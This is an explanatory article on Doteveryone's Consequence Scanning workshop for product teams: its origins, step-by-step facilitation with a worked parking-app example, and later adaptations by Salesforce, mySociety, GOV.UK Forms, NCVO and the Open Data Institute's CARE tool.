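# Consequence Scanning: Doteveryone's workshop method for anticipating what a product will do

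## Why Doteveryone designed a workshop for product teams

Consequence Scanning is a workshop of about an hour in which the people building a digital product list the effects it may have on its users and everyone else, and decide what to do about them. The British think tank Doteveryone released it in April 2019 as a free manual with a printable kit.

Doteveryone was a charity that grew out of the BBC's Dimbleby Lecture on 30 March 2015, in which the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox called for an organisation to boost the civic, non-commercial side of the internet. According to Doteveryone's *Five years fighting for better tech for everyone* (2020), it wanted responsible technology to become normal in business, in policymaking and in what the public expects. So it worked with companies, surveyed public attitudes and proposed a new regulator. It closed in May 2020 after five years, and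 other organisations took over its work.

### The trustmark that came first

Doteveryone's early idea for changing companies was a trustmark, a label like the FairTrade mark on food, to show customers that a company made its technology responsibly. Laura James writes in *Why we haven't made a trustmark for technology* that in 2017 she and her colleagues had in mind a public online store of evidence about the practices of each company with the mark. The company would keep the evidence up to date as its product changed, and consumer groups could reuse it.

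In late 2017 Doteveryone tried this out over two months with seven start-ups, all with a social purpose, and published the findings as *Exploring a Trustworthy Tech System* (2018). The evidence was the hardest part, because some of it was commercially sensitive and assembling it added work for people who were already very busy. Having a framework that let them spot ways to work better helped the start-ups most. James calls this surprising, because these companies already put responsible practice first.

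A trial with seven well-meaning start-ups is a small basis for a strategy. It can show that goodwill alone does not tell a team what to look for, but not how a company with less goodwill would use the same framework. James had other reasons for dropping the mark that didn't depend on the trial. A checklist for fitness trackers would not fit other products, and a standard for today's products might not fit next year's. Checking and enforcing any standard would take a large organisation and several years. She also doubted that consumers, short of time and money, would choose by the label.

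The other obvious option was a written code, and many already existed. In Doteveryone's *Tech ethics in practice* (2018), James pointed developers to the code of the ACM, an international society of computing professionals, and to the principles of Britain's Engineering Council, but added that it was not always obvious how to apply them. She noted "a lack of practical support and tools for businesses" in a passage that the philanthropy site Giving Compass reprinted.

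By July 2018 Doteveryone had cut its framework from ten areas to three. In Doteveryone's *A model to help tech companies make responsible technology a reality* (2018), Sam Brown, who later created Consequence Scanning, presented them as context (the world a product enters), consequences (the unintended effects it may have there) and contribution (what people give to the product and get back from it). The model was meant to give teams room to foresee effects and work out how to handle them, and Brown wrote that it was not "an ethical bible" that dictates right and wrong. The workshop grew out of the consequences area.

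### What agile teams were missing

Doteveryone's tool took the form of a meeting to suit the way many software teams work. In agile development, a team builds a product in short cycles, often of a few weeks. It makes a small part, releases it, watches how people use it and changes course if necessary. The team organises this routine around a few recurring meetings, such as one to plan the next cycle and one to look back on the last. Practitioners call these meetings agile events, or ceremonies. Each has a fixed purpose and a timebox, a time limit the team sets beforehand and keeps to. The team also maintains a roadmap, the plan for where the product should go over the coming months, and a backlog, the ordered list of work still to do. The team is unlikely to spend much time on a concern that never gets into the backlog.

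Brown described the problems with this routine on 13 February 2019, in Doteveryone's *An Agile approach to designing for the consequences of technology*. Agile teams are good at fixing a product quickly after something goes wrong. But once a project is under way, they have no formal point at which to ask what effects a feature will have beyond users' interactions with it. They also design for the individual consumer, and rarely ask what happens when very large numbers of people use the product. Watching one parent use an app, for example, would not show whether private, digital support for childcare could lead to a cut in government-funded services. That question came from a later session with start-ups and appears in Doteveryone's *Tech for Good startups consider the unintended consequences*.

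Doteveryone summed up its year of research in *Avoiding unintended consequences through an agile approach* (2019), a post for Digital Catapult, a British technology innovation agency. Doteveryone had found that many practitioners could recognise problems in what they were making but had "no dedicated time or methods" for raising and addressing them consistently.

Doteveryone started the TechTransformed programme to deal with this. It offered product teams free tools, including Consequence Scanning and a companion exercise, Product Principles, for keeping a product in line with an organisation's mission and values. Doteveryone announced in early 2019 that the programme had funding from Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam.

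### What the tech workers said

While the programme was getting started, Doteveryone commissioned a survey of the people it was meant for. The polling company Ipsos MORI questioned 1,010 British technology workers online between 25 February and 6 March 2019, and Miller and Coldicutt (2019), in *People, Power and Technology*, reported the results that May. (Catherine Miller wrote the report; Rachel Coldicutt, then Doteveryone's chief executive, edited it.)

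Of these workers, 28% had seen decisions at work about a technology that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society. Among those working in artificial intelligence, 59% had. Of the 287 people who had seen such decisions, 18% left their company as a result (53 people, or about one in twenty of the whole sample). The answers show that unease about product decisions was common, but they are workers' own judgements of what might do harm, so we can't use them to work out how many of the products went on to hurt anyone.

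The demand for help was much broader. Of the respondents, 63% wanted more opportunity to assess the effects of their products, and 78% said they would like practical methods, workshops and resources for doing so. At the time they relied mostly on their own moral compass, conversations with colleagues and internet searches, and they ranked anticipating consequences as the lowest priority in their work. It is easy to say in a survey that you would like more resources, so the 78% figure doesn't show how many teams would set aside an hour to use them. Still, the answers are consistent with the diagnosis that people were willing but lacked a method.

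Brown's team ran the workshop in public on 31 January 2019, almost four weeks before polling began for Doteveryone's survey of workers, so the survey can't have been the reason for the design. Doteveryone's later account, *Responsible Innovation*, puts the survey first and presents TechTransformed as a response to the demand it revealed. The survey is evidence that the designers had guessed right about what workers wanted.

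### What the choice of a meeting gained and gave up

An agile event suits the problem as Doteveryone saw it. Teams already know how such meetings work, so a new one needs little explaining. Because the event recurs, teams consider consequences again when the product changes. Its main output, a log of consequences with someone responsible for acting on them, can go straight into the backlog. The post for Digital Catapult recommended holding the session early, before people have done the work and become attached to their ideas. A code of principles has none of these features. Only 2% of the tech workers surveyed thought a voluntary commitment, such as a "hippocratic oath" for technology, would be the most effective way to limit harm.

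Brown's career may also have influenced the choice. Before joining Doteveryone, she had led business change in Canadian financial technology, including a move to agile working.

The workshop lacks the outside scrutiny of the trustmark, which would have let customers and consumer groups examine the evidence. The log of a Consequence Scanning session belongs to the team, and the method doesn't require anyone to publish it or give outsiders a way to object to it. If a team lists a serious harm and ships the product anyway, the public may never hear of it.

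The team also judges consequences by its own organisation's standards. Brown and Coldicutt (2019) wrote in *Adopting an Agile Approach to Designing for Consequences* that participants must know what their organisation considers positive. This keeps the session short, since nobody has to settle what is good in general. But a company that counts every extra minute in its app as a success may well class compulsive use as a positive consequence, and the workshop has no independent standard for correcting that.

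The workers surveyed most often named their companies' focus on revenue and growth as the main obstacle to considering consequences. A meeting can give people time to raise a concern, but it doesn't change the sales target. The workers most often chose government regulation as the best way to make companies live up to their responsibilities.

Doteveryone would probably have accepted most of this. It was campaigning for regulation at the same time, and never offered the workshop as a substitute for it. The survey also gives some support for working from the inside. Of those who reported a concern, whether to a colleague, a manager or an outside body, 79% said it was resolved satisfactorily. The workshop seems a sensible choice for a team that wants to do better, and it was available years before a trustmark could have been, but it is the wrong tool for a company that needs outside pressure.

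### Intended and unintended consequences

The workshop turns on three questions, and the opening one asks for a product's intended and unintended consequences. Both terms are easy to misread.

An intended consequence is an effect the team means the product to have, and an unintended consequence is one the team does not aim for. Either kind can be good or bad, which gives four combinations. The Murray Design Playbook's *Consequence Scanning*, an online guide for design teams, suggests identifying intended consequences by restating the project's requirements as effects on the world as well as on the organisation.

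Safety Tech Network's *Consequence Scanning* describes a session in which Brown used a made-up case. In it, a children's online game adds a feature that lets players post photos of themselves with their high scores.

- **Intended and good:** the makers want a friendly community to form around the game, and it does.
- **Intended and bad:** suppose the makers also want children to see more advertising, because advertising pays for the game. They get what they aimed at, and the children are worse off.
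- **Unintended and bad:** predators use the photos to find children.
- **Unintended and good:** suppose a child who has moved to another town keeps up with old classmates through the posts, a use that never crossed the makers' minds.

Some real products also have good effects that their makers didn't expect. The original workshop prompts, from Doteveryone (2019), included the example of classical musicians who had begun reading their music from tablets instead of paper. A team that finds such an effect early can decide to aim for it, which makes it an intended consequence.

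An unintended consequence can also be foreseen. In teaching material for the Mozilla Foundation, Vance Ricks defines an unanticipated consequence as one that people did not know about, and an unintended one as simply one they did not mean to bring about. The makers of the game can see the danger from predators before release, and it remains unintended because nobody wants it. The workshop depends on this distinction, because nobody could answer the opening question if unintended consequences were by definition unforeseeable.

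The label therefore describes what a team was aiming at, and the team is still responsible for a harm it foresaw and let through. The label can also depend on wording, since a team that describes its aims narrowly enough can make almost any harm look like an accident. Participants in Brown's session listed "attracting interest from investors and advertisers" as intended and "overconsumption of advertising" as unintended, though the second follows rather closely from the first.

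### From premiere to "Version 2"

Doteveryone premiered the workshop on 31 January 2019 in a one-hour session for delegates at Responsible Tech 2019, its conference of more than 250 people. In a post two weeks later, Brown promised a kit and hoped for widespread adoption by the end of the year. Doteveryone released the manual and kit in April, under a licence that lets others adapt and share them for non-commercial purposes.

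Doteveryone then began teaching people to use them. In *An introduction to a new agile event* (2019), it invited up to five organisations to its London offices on the evening of 22 May. Each had to send at least two colleagues along with the applicant and bring a real product, service or feature to work on. In June, Brown and Coldicutt presented the method to business readers through Cutter, an American publisher of management and technology advice. *Agile Approach to Designing for Consequences* (Brown and Coldicutt, 2019) made the case for it on 17 June, and *Consequence Scanning* (Brown and Coldicutt, 2019), a short introduction, followed on 26 June. Safety Tech Network credits Brown with creating the method.

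Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Making Waves* reviews the think tank's progress after a little over three months. Doteveryone had run sessions at meetups, the technology festival CogX19 and a design festival in Scotland, as well as with companies, founders and incubators. It was collecting feedback through a short survey and planned to release a second version in the autumn.

Doteveryone was still working on the tools in October 2019, when its new commercial director wrote in *Embedding responsible technology practices in businesses* (2019) about building new versions and looking at how to measure their results. In February 2020, Doteveryone released a new edition of just one part of the kit, the prompts that help participants think of unintended consequences. Doteveryone's *Unintended Consequences of Digital Technology* (2020), labelled "Version 2", replaces the news stories that illustrated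 the 2019 prompts with lists of causes. It also changes some headings. "Negative impact on the planet" became "Impact on the environment", and the entries under it include innovation for environmental protection. The new heading fits the definition better, since an unintended effect can be a good one.

Doteveryone seems never to have released a second version of the *Consequence Scanning* manual. The kit's official page still has the label "Version 1", next to Doteveryone's promise to keep improving the event and the manual in response to feedback.

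## How to run a session, step by step

On the kit's project page, Doteveryone worded the workshop's three questions like this:

1. "What are the intended and unintended consequences of this product or feature?" Participants answer in writing, which takes up roughly the first half of the session.
2. "What are the positive consequences we want to focus on?" Participants answer by voting.
3. "What are the consequences we want to mitigate?" They vote on this at the same time.

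The wording of the last question matters because it covers harms the team intends as well as accidents, and also consequences that are good on the whole but still need limiting. *What is consequence scanning?*, a guide from mySociety, a British charity that builds online civic services, limits the corresponding question to unintended consequences. With that wording, the makers of the children's game could leave their extra advertising off the list, because they meant children to see it. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which now looks after the kit, has kept Doteveryone's questions word for word in its *Consequence and Risk Evaluation (CARE) tool*.

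### The eight steps

Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure*, a printable sheet in the kit, has eight steps. The first four are for coming up with ideas, and the last four are for deciding what to do about them. The sheet gives no reasons for the steps, but the Murray Design Playbook gives some, and others are fairly easy to work out.

1. Introduction. The facilitator explains the focus of the session and posts up the intended consequences. Everyone then starts from the same idea of what the product is for, and nobody spends writing time on effects the team already knows it wants.
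2. Quiet time. The facilitator asks the first question, and people write down answers alone, drawing on their own expertise and experience. The Murray Design Playbook recommends working independently because it lowers the barrier of seniority. A junior developer who has already written a note can't be put off by what the director says next.
3. Affinity sorting. Participants post their notes and group similar ones. This shows how many separate ideas there are, and it stops people from later splitting their votes among five notes about the same thing.
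4. More quiet time. People read the board and add consequences that other people's notes have brought to mind. The first round tends to produce whatever each person was already worried about, so this is the best chance of finding something new.
5. Action sorting. The group sorts the consequences into three categories (act, influence or monitor) by how much control it has over them.
6. Dot voting. The facilitator asks the second and third questions, and everyone marks their choices on the notes at once. This is quick and makes it harder to wait and copy the boss. Dots in two colours keep the answers to the two questions apart.
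7. Discussion. The group works out what the consequences it can act on mean for the product, looks for quick wins and assigns responsibilities.
8. End. The facilitator thanks everyone for taking part.

Voting is probably the weakest of these steps. The dots show how many people in the room care about a consequence, not how bad it would be. A severe harm to a small group may get a dot only from the one participant who knows that group. The team behind GOV.UK Forms, a British government service for making online forms, used a variation that helps. *Consequence scanning* (2023), by the team's designers, describes how the team first separated the positive outcomes from those it wanted to mitigate, then voted on which were riskiest. Some outcomes belonged in both groups. A facilitator who keeps to Doteveryone's order can get some of the same benefit by reading out any serious harms that got few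 dots before the discussion begins.

### Act, influence, monitor and the log

In the post for Digital Catapult, Doteveryone defined the categories by what the participants can do:

- Act: the people in the room can deal with the consequence directly. The example in Salesforce's *Plan a Consequence Scanning Workshop*, a training unit from the business software company, is providing the technical support that makes a product more accessible.
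- Influence: the people in the room can't decide the outcome, but they can affect it through their networks. Salesforce's example is taking a concern about a harmful feature to the organisation's leadership.
- Monitor: the consequence is out of their control, but they should understand it better and keep watching it. Salesforce mentions the political climate and global trends.

The category therefore depends on who attends. A flaw in the pricing model belongs under "influence" if all the participants are engineers, but under "act on" if the head of sales is there too.

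A team that puts a consequence under "monitor" still has a responsibility to learn more about it, according to Brown, who described all three categories to Safety Tech Network as kinds of responsibility. Doteveryone's structure sheet requires less, since its discussion step covers only consequences the group can act on. The Murray Design Playbook extends the discussion to those the group can influence. A team that takes Brown's description seriously should also name someone to watch each important consequence under "monitor" and set a date for reporting back.

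The consequence log also includes the suggestions nobody chose, so the team can return to them later. In QA Hiccupps' *Result!* (2022), a software tester who had tried the method at a Cambridge meetup pointed out that the suggested log has no entry for who a consequence affects. An extra column fills this gap.

The group can settle some consequences quickly, during the session. The rest go into the backlog or the team's planning sessions. After its workshop, the GOV.UK Forms team decided what to solve now, next or later, wrote action tickets, and sent a summary to colleagues who missed the session.

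### What to decide beforehand

A narrow subject works better than a broad one. The GOV.UK Forms team found this, and Salesforce recommends examining one feature or aspect of a product because it leads to more meaningful conclusions. But a session on one feature will probably miss harms that come from several features together, or from the whole product once millions of people use it. A team can keep most sessions narrow and look at the whole product when it plans its roadmap.

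Doteveryone recommends running a session when a product is first conceived, during roadmap planning, and when a feature is created. mySociety found that if a session comes too early in the design process, the consequences are very general, and people bring their own assumptions and often focus on the wrong things. The GOV.UK Forms team likewise found the method "not that useful with new and undefined ideas". Only two organisations reported this, but it is plausible, because people can't say much about the effects of something nobody has described. Doteveryone's argument for going early, that people aren't yet attached to their work, still holds. The best time is probably when the team can say who will use the thing and what it will do, but hasn't begun to build it.

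Brown also advised repeating the exercise whenever the team makes a decision or changes its idea of the product. Few teams could keep that up. The GOV.UK Forms designers suggest more practical triggers, such as a big change to the service, a feature that will take a lot of work and strongly affect users, or a service with sensitive effects on people's lives or the planet.

The choice of participants largely determines what the session can find. For Digital Catapult's readers, Doteveryone listed these people in addition to the core team:

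- researchers and designers, who represent the users
- security, infrastructure and risk specialists, who are likely to think of misuse and breakdowns
- marketing, sales, communications and customer service staff, who deal with users and hear their complaints
- policy or corporate responsibility staff, who look beyond the individual customer

Doteveryone invited people from outside the daily work because they can be more candid about it. The Murray Design Playbook also recommends including people who can make lasting decisions, because without them a good discussion may lead to no action. A small start-up can invite friends and peers. When Doteveryone ran a session for ten founders at Bethnal Green Ventures, a London programme for start-ups with a social purpose, the founders worked on the risks of one another's products.

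Doteveryone's list includes people who speak for users, but no actual users. mySociety wants both the users of a service and the officials who run it to attend, and NCVO's *Consequence scanning when you work with technology*, guidance from a membership body for English charities, recommends including the community the product should help. They have a good case, because a researcher who has interviewed disabled drivers still knows less than those drivers do about being disabled. But staff may be less frank about their product's faults in front of customers, and guests need a briefing because, as Brown and Coldicutt wrote, participants must know what the product is intended to do before they can judge its consequences. Inviting some members of a particular group seems worth the trouble when the product could seriously hurt that group.

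Brown advised never running a session longer than 45 minutes to an hour. NCVO suggests 15 minutes for a low-risk situation and longer for a high-risk one. Salesforce Ben, a website for Salesforce users, recommends using a timer but warns against cutting off a conversation that is making progress. The GOV.UK Forms team found that its own one-hour session had too many activities and too little discussion, and suggested a series of workshops instead. A first session will probably need the full hour, since teams get faster with practice. Brown compared the method to a board game that people can play straight from the instructions but need a few games to play well.

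Some of the work can happen in advance. The GOV.UK Forms team sent out prompt questions and opened its online board beforehand so that people who couldn't attend could still contribute. Salesforce has participants list the intended consequences before the session.

### The prompt cards

People who write in silence can run out of ideas or think only of the product's user. Doteveryone's prompt cards give them six headings to help them think more widely. Doteveryone changed five of these headings in the 2020 edition, which replaced news stories with causes.

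| April 2019 | February 2020 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of digital understanding | Imbalance in the benefits of technology | Broader: covers unequal access and power as well as understanding |
| Unintended users and uses | Unforeseen uses | Mostly the name: users nobody imagined are still among the causes |
| Weak reliability, security, monitoring and support | Erosion of trust | Moves from the technical fault to its effect on people, and adds taking information without permission |
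| Changes in norms and behaviours | Changes in norms and behaviours | Same heading, with design incentives now among the causes |
| Displacement | Displacement and societal shifts | Adds new economies and business models |
| Negative impact on the planet | Impact on the environment | Allows for good effects |

In 2019, the card on digital understanding used the news story of an abandoned £10 billion IT system for Britain's National Health Service to illustrate what happens when buyers don't understand the technology they are paying for. The same card cited "Machine Bias", an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into biased software used across the United States to predict who would commit crimes. The card on weak reliability described Apple's removal of the blogging service Tumblr from its App Store because of child sexual abuse material. Tumblr explained that an audit had found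 content that was missing from the industry database it relied on.

Cases like these are easier to remember than a cause such as "privacy without context", which won't mean much to a newcomer. But the cases may lead people to look for the same scandals again, while the causes apply to almost any product. Using the newer headings with a few of the older cases gives some of the benefits of both.

Turning the headings into questions about the product also helps. mySociety asks who the unintended users of a service could be, such as private companies using a public service for profit. One of the GOV.UK Forms team's prompts was "Who will be accountable when something goes wrong?" At Bethnal Green Ventures, Doteveryone warmed the founders up by having them take a consequence to its extreme, which was often nuclear destruction. They then discussed more likely effects, such as outsiders pretending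 to belong to a marginalised group to get support meant for its members.

### A worked example: the parking app

mySociety's designer demonstrated the method at LocalGovCamp, an event about local government, with a fictional app for reporting parking violations. The charity had a practical reason to be interested. It was expanding FixMyStreet Pro, its map-based reporting service, to noise and antisocial behaviour, where residents report people rather than things. Only the app comes from mySociety. The team, timings, numbers and consequences that follow are illustrative.

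A council wants to let residents send the parking department a photo of a badly parked car, along with its location. Eight people attend the session: a product manager, a developer, a designer, a user researcher, a parking officer, the head of customer service and two residents, one of whom has a disabled parking permit. A ninth person facilitates and doesn't vote. The group has an hour.

In the introduction (5 minutes), the product manager describes the feature and posts three intended consequences: officers will reach blocked pavements sooner, staff will spend less time on parking calls, and the council will issue more fines. During the quiet time (8 minutes), the eight participants write 30 notes about unintended consequences. They post the notes and sort them into six groups (8 minutes). The largest group is about neighbours using the app to pursue a feud.

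In the second quiet round (5 minutes), they write nine more notes. Four belong to existing groups and five form two new ones. Reading about feuds reminds the resident with the permit that strangers already accuse her of parking illegally, and the app would make that easier. The researcher realises that many reports from one junction could mean its road markings are confusing. They now have eight groups of unintended consequences and three intended ones, which makes eleven consequences to sort.

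In the action sorting (8 minutes), the group puts four consequences under act, four under influence and three under monitor. They argue about patrols, which may drift towards streets where more people have the app. The parking officer knows the problem well but doesn't set the rota, so this consequence goes under influence. If the head of parking had come, it would have gone under act.

For the dot voting (4 minutes), each person gets two green dots for consequences to focus on and three red dots for consequences to mitigate, 40 dots in all. Two of the red dots land on the extra fines, which the council intends. The discussion (20 minutes) starts with the consequences that have the most dots. The designer offers a quick win for permit holders, a line of text asking people to check for a permit before they report a car. The facilitator then thanks everyone and closes the session (2 minutes).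 The product manager tidies up the log the same afternoon:

| Category | Consequence | Who it affects | Dots | Owner and next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Residents report the same neighbour again and again | The neighbour | 7 red | Product manager. Backlog: flag repeated reports of one car from the same account |
| Act | Residents report cars that a disabled permit allows to park there | Disabled drivers | 6 red | Designer. Quick win: add the line about permits |
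| Act | Photos show passers-by | Passers-by | 5 red | Developer. Backlog: blur faces before the app stores a photo |
| Act | Staff spend less time on calls (intended) | Council staff | 2 green | Head of customer service. Count calls before and after launch |
| Influence | Officers reach blocked pavements sooner (intended) | Pedestrians, wheelchair users | 8 green | Parking officer. Backlog: add an "urgent" option for blocked pavements |
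| Influence | Reports reveal confusing road markings | Drivers | 6 green | Researcher. Backlog: produce a map of reports for the roads department |
| Influence | Patrols drift towards streets with more app users | Residents of other streets | 3 red | Product manager. Backlog: send the head of parking a monthly count by street |
| Influence | The council issues more fines (intended) | Drivers | 2 red | Product manager. Ask the head of parking about warnings for first offences |
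| Monitor | Neighbours report each other instead of talking | Residents | 1 red | Head of customer service. Review complaints after three months |
| Monitor | Drivers move to streets outside the area | Residents there | None | Parking officer. Ask colleagues in the next district after three months |
| Monitor | Private parking firms pay people for photos | Drivers | None | No owner. Look again at the next session |

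At the next planning meeting, the product manager brings the five backlog items, and the team weighs them against its other work. It puts blurring faces first, although two other harms got more red dots, because the app would start collecting pictures of passers-by on the day it launched.

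## How Salesforce and others adapted the method, and who maintains it now

Many organisations adapted Consequence Scanning to suit their own work. Salesforce published the most detailed adaptation, which came from an ethics office it set up after a dispute with its staff.

### Salesforce's ethics office

In June 2018, more than 650 Salesforce employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Marc Benioff, to reconsider the company's contract with US Customs and Border Protection. At the time, the US government was separating migrant children from their parents at the border. Fortune (2018) reported that Benioff called the separations immoral but refused, saying the agency's policy didn't involve Salesforce's software.

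A month after the letter, Benioff announced an Office of Ethical and Humane Use. According to the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), he wanted a central office to spot ethical problems early, because the company had been dealing with them one at a time. Two of this case study's four lead authors worked for Salesforce, so it is largely the company's own account. Paula Goldman became the office's chief at the end of 2018. She came from Omidyar Network, which funded TechTransformed, and that connection may help explain why Salesforce chose Doteveryone's method.

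The letter had called for rules on how customers may use Salesforce's products and a better process for designing them. The workshop helps only with the design process. An advisory council of staff and outside experts considers the rules for customers, and top management decides. A team scanning a new feature has no say in who buys it, and the argument about customers has continued. In February 2026, Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* reported that more than 1,400 employees backed a new letter calling on Benioff to cancel any potential business with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

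### What Build with Intention changed

Salesforce used its version internally before publishing it in November 2021 as *The Build with Intention Toolkit*. Salesforce also borrowed from the EthicalOS Toolkit, a guide to technology risks by Omidyar Network and the forecasting organisation Institute for the Future. It kept Doteveryone's questions almost unchanged but spelled out that the last one covers "intended or unintended consequences".

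The first change is that participants answer the opening question alone before the meeting, and bring their notes or enter them in a shared document. The facilitator then starts with the patterns in those answers, while anyone who didn't prepare catches up. This gives people much longer to think than a few quiet minutes in a meeting. In its online training, Salesforce asks people to prepare only the intended consequences. The toolkit's version seems better, because unintended consequences are harder to think of and the extra time helps more with them.

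Next, the group places its notes on a map with two axes, positive against negative and intended against unintended. In Doteveryone's session, people first list intended and unintended consequences, then vote on which to encourage or mitigate, so they never see the four combinations together. The map lets them notice an empty quadrant and ask whether it should be empty.

Salesforce provides a practice scenario. A data company offers free health insurance to anyone who installs a smart toilet and sends in its data. The toilet can detect pregnancy, infectious diseases, stress hormones, blood sugar levels, and alcohol and drug use. Under the contract, the company may use the data for any purpose, including selling it, targeting advertisements and sharing it with the government. Participants fill in the map themselves. These entries are illustrative:

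| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | People who couldn't afford health insurance get it | Health officials notice an outbreak early because many toilets detect the same infection |
| Negative | The company sells the news of a customer's pregnancy to advertisers | The toilet tests visitors and children, who never signed the contract |

The sale of pregnancy data is deliberate. The contract allows it, and the free insurance presumably depends on such income, so tighter security wouldn't solve the problem. The team would have to change the business model or drop the product. Salesforce raises that choice directly by asking participants "Should we build this?", while Doteveryone's three questions do not.

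The map's single axis for good and bad is also a weakness, because selling the data is good for the company and bad for the customer. Writing the affected group on each note would help, as would letting a consequence appear in two quadrants.

The third change is more attention to accessibility and inclusion. Salesforce asks organisers to think about who is missing from the room, and lists groups that product teams often overlook: people with disabilities (including temporary ones), people who can't read, people using a second language, and people without stable housing or immigration papers, among others. It also supplies a guide with questions under five headings, which the World Economic Forum reproduces:

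- protect data
- consider all populations
- mitigate bias and uphold human dignity
- increase access and inclusion
- prevent harms and misuse

A team using this guide is much more likely than one using Doteveryone's cards to ask whether a blind person can use its product. But unlike the cards, the guide has no heading for the environment, so a team building something that uses a lot of energy or hardware should add one.

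Salesforce splits the work into a 60-minute session and a 30-minute follow-up. In the first, participants collect, map and discuss consequences. In the follow-up, which can also take place in writing, they sort the consequences into "act", "influence" and "monitor" and assign owners. Voting also serves a different purpose: participants mark whether each consequence under "act" or "influence" is positive, negative or both, and team leaders then help set the priorities.

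This leaves more time for discussion, and a serious harm doesn't drop down the list just because few people voted for it. But more depends on the managers, and the person who raised the harm may not be there when they choose. If someone cancels the follow-up, the team has a full map but nobody responsible for anything on it. Teams can easily guard against this by booking both meetings at the start.

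Salesforce was still promoting the method in 2026, mostly under its original name. In August, its *Ethics by Design* page described Consequence Scanning as one way its teams consider outcomes, and credited Doteveryone without mentioning Build with Intention. Salesforce's public training unit *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts* includes the sentence "We use this process at Salesforce" and calls the workshop "productive friction", meaning a checkpoint that makes people pause. Goldman was still in her post, according to her UN Global Compact speaker profile, *Paula Goldman*. Salesforce doesn't say on either page how many teams hold sessions, so the workshop could be anything from a routine step to an occasional exercise.

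### Versions for public services and charities

In Britain, Connected Places Catapult, an innovation centre for cities and transport, adapted the method to its needs. A board member of the charity mySociety put it in touch with the centre for its work on noise and antisocial behaviour. mySociety's subsidiary for council services, SocietyWorks (2020), then used the exercise in workshops on noise reporting with the London borough of Hackney. Afterwards it built an early version of the reporting tool for the council to test.

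mySociety has participants consider the intended consequences separately for the organisation, the service's users and the wider community. This deals with some of the trouble with Salesforce's map, since a benefit to the council no longer hides a cost to residents. It matters particularly for noise complaints, where the person complained about may never use the service at all.

mySociety also added causal mapping, in which the group works out which consequences lead to others. Suppose that easier reporting leads to repeated complaints about the same party, which take up officers' time, so that someone with a serious noise problem waits longer for a visit. Three notes on the board would then be one chain, and grouping duplicate reports near the start of it could prevent the rest. Dot voting might instead send the team after the long waits, which are the most visible part of the problem. The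 map is only as good as the group's guesses about causes, though, so a team should check the important links once the service is running.

mySociety's third question covers only unintended consequences, so participants in a workshop on a noise-reporting tool could overlook a harm the council intends. For example, the council might want the tool to produce more evidence for enforcement against tenants, who could then lose their homes. Doteveryone's wording would let the group limit that harm, perhaps by requiring an officer to visit before the council acts.

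mySociety's instructions leave a similar gap for benefits. For the second question, the group sorts only the intended consequences, so an unexpected benefit could go unused. Both gaps may come from loose wording, and a facilitator can close them by using Doteveryone's questions with mySociety's viewpoints and causal map.

mySociety has found a use for the method inside the charity as well. Its anti-racism action group uses it to consider whom future services might reach or exclude.

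The GOV.UK Forms team held its session in 2023 because it was about to open its form-building service to more of government. It kept Doteveryone's three categories but took only the consequences under "act" and "influence" into the later stages. After the workshop, the team mapped how the main themes related and looked for outcomes that threatened other work on its roadmap. It then invited colleagues to comment on the results that had surprised it. This is a sensible way to fit the method into a large project, but a team that sorts consequences by risk to its own roadmap may neglect harms that affect only outsiders.

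NCVO changed the method the most. Its guidance for charities, last reviewed in March 2021, keeps the name but replaces the three questions with a list. Charities first consider how the service could improve the world, then direct harm, and then indirect harm such as crime, addiction, leaked data or fundraising that hurts someone. The list includes a question about what the charity plans to do without telling the people involved, and whether it would be at risk if that appeared in the news.

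A small charity can work through this list without a facilitator or cards. NCVO also asks where the benefits are worth the risks, which Doteveryone leaves to the discussion, and wants the charity's board to consider its ethical values and how it ranks them. But NCVO gives no procedure for sorting the answers or naming owners, so a charity that uses the list should add a log.

### The Open Data Institute and the CARE tool

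Doteveryone announced its closure in May 2020, saying that the debate it had wanted to start was now mainstream and that many other organisations were working on it. Its research went to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies data and AI. The TechTransformed tools went to the Open Data Institute, a non-profit company founded in 2012 by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and the AI researcher Nigel Shadbolt.

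The Open Data Institute planned to combine the kit with its own tools, such as the Data Ethics Canvas, and to offer training and workshops. It later built the Consequence and Risk Evaluation (CARE) tool, a website that takes users through a scan and produces a risk register. A risk register is a standard project management document that lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious it is, and the planned response. Many organisations already review these registers regularly, so a consequence recorded there may get more attention than one in a separate log.

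A user needs an ODI account, and can either practise on an example or start a new project. The work then goes roughly like this:

1. Describe the project, the data it uses and the people it affects.
2. List the consequences, both positive and negative.
3. Assess the impact and likelihood of each one to find the main risks.
4. Plan actions to reduce or manage them, with measures for checking whether the actions work.
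5. Download the register as a Word document, or export the data for use in other software.

The Open Data Institute's *ODI Care Tool*, the notes that accompany the tool's code, describes a version that uses ChatGPT to suggest consequences, assess the risks, propose actions and recommend the measures.

Assessing impact separately from likelihood improves on dot voting because a rare but terrible harm stands out even if only one person thought of it. The danger is that one employee could complete the whole assessment alone, accepting the AI's suggestions. The result would look like the record of a team's discussion, even though nobody from customer service or the affected community had contributed. The ODI tells users to evaluate the suggestions carefully and lets them share assessments with colleagues. A safer approach is to hold the workshop first, enter the results in CARE, and then ask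 the AI what the group missed.

By November 2026, CARE had reached version 3.2.2. According to the Open Data Institute's *Consequence and Risk Evaluation (CARE)* page, a free account covers one evaluation, with collaboration and the downloads but no AI features. ODI members get unlimited evaluations and the AI features. Organisations with an enterprise subscription can also use their own AI provider and report templates, and connect CARE to other systems. The ODI's older announcement of the tool, which offered AI to free users as well, is out of date on this point.

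### Careful Industries and Consequential

Two of the people behind the original method also continued working on it after Doteveryone closed. Rachel Coldicutt's consultancy, Careful Industries, developed an updated format and tested it in June 2025 on the ethical procurement of AI by local authorities. This differs from the original use because a council buying a system can't redesign it, but can choose another supplier, put conditions in the contract or decide not to buy. Careful Industries doesn't seem to have published the results.

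Careful Industries sells the updated version of Consequence Scanning, adapted for AI, through its *Careful AI* page to organisations that are using AI tools. The package includes three workshops, training, access to the updated toolkit and a plan for managing risk. Prices start at £6,000 plus VAT, which is a lot for a method whose original manual is free, although the buyer is also paying for advice on its own case.

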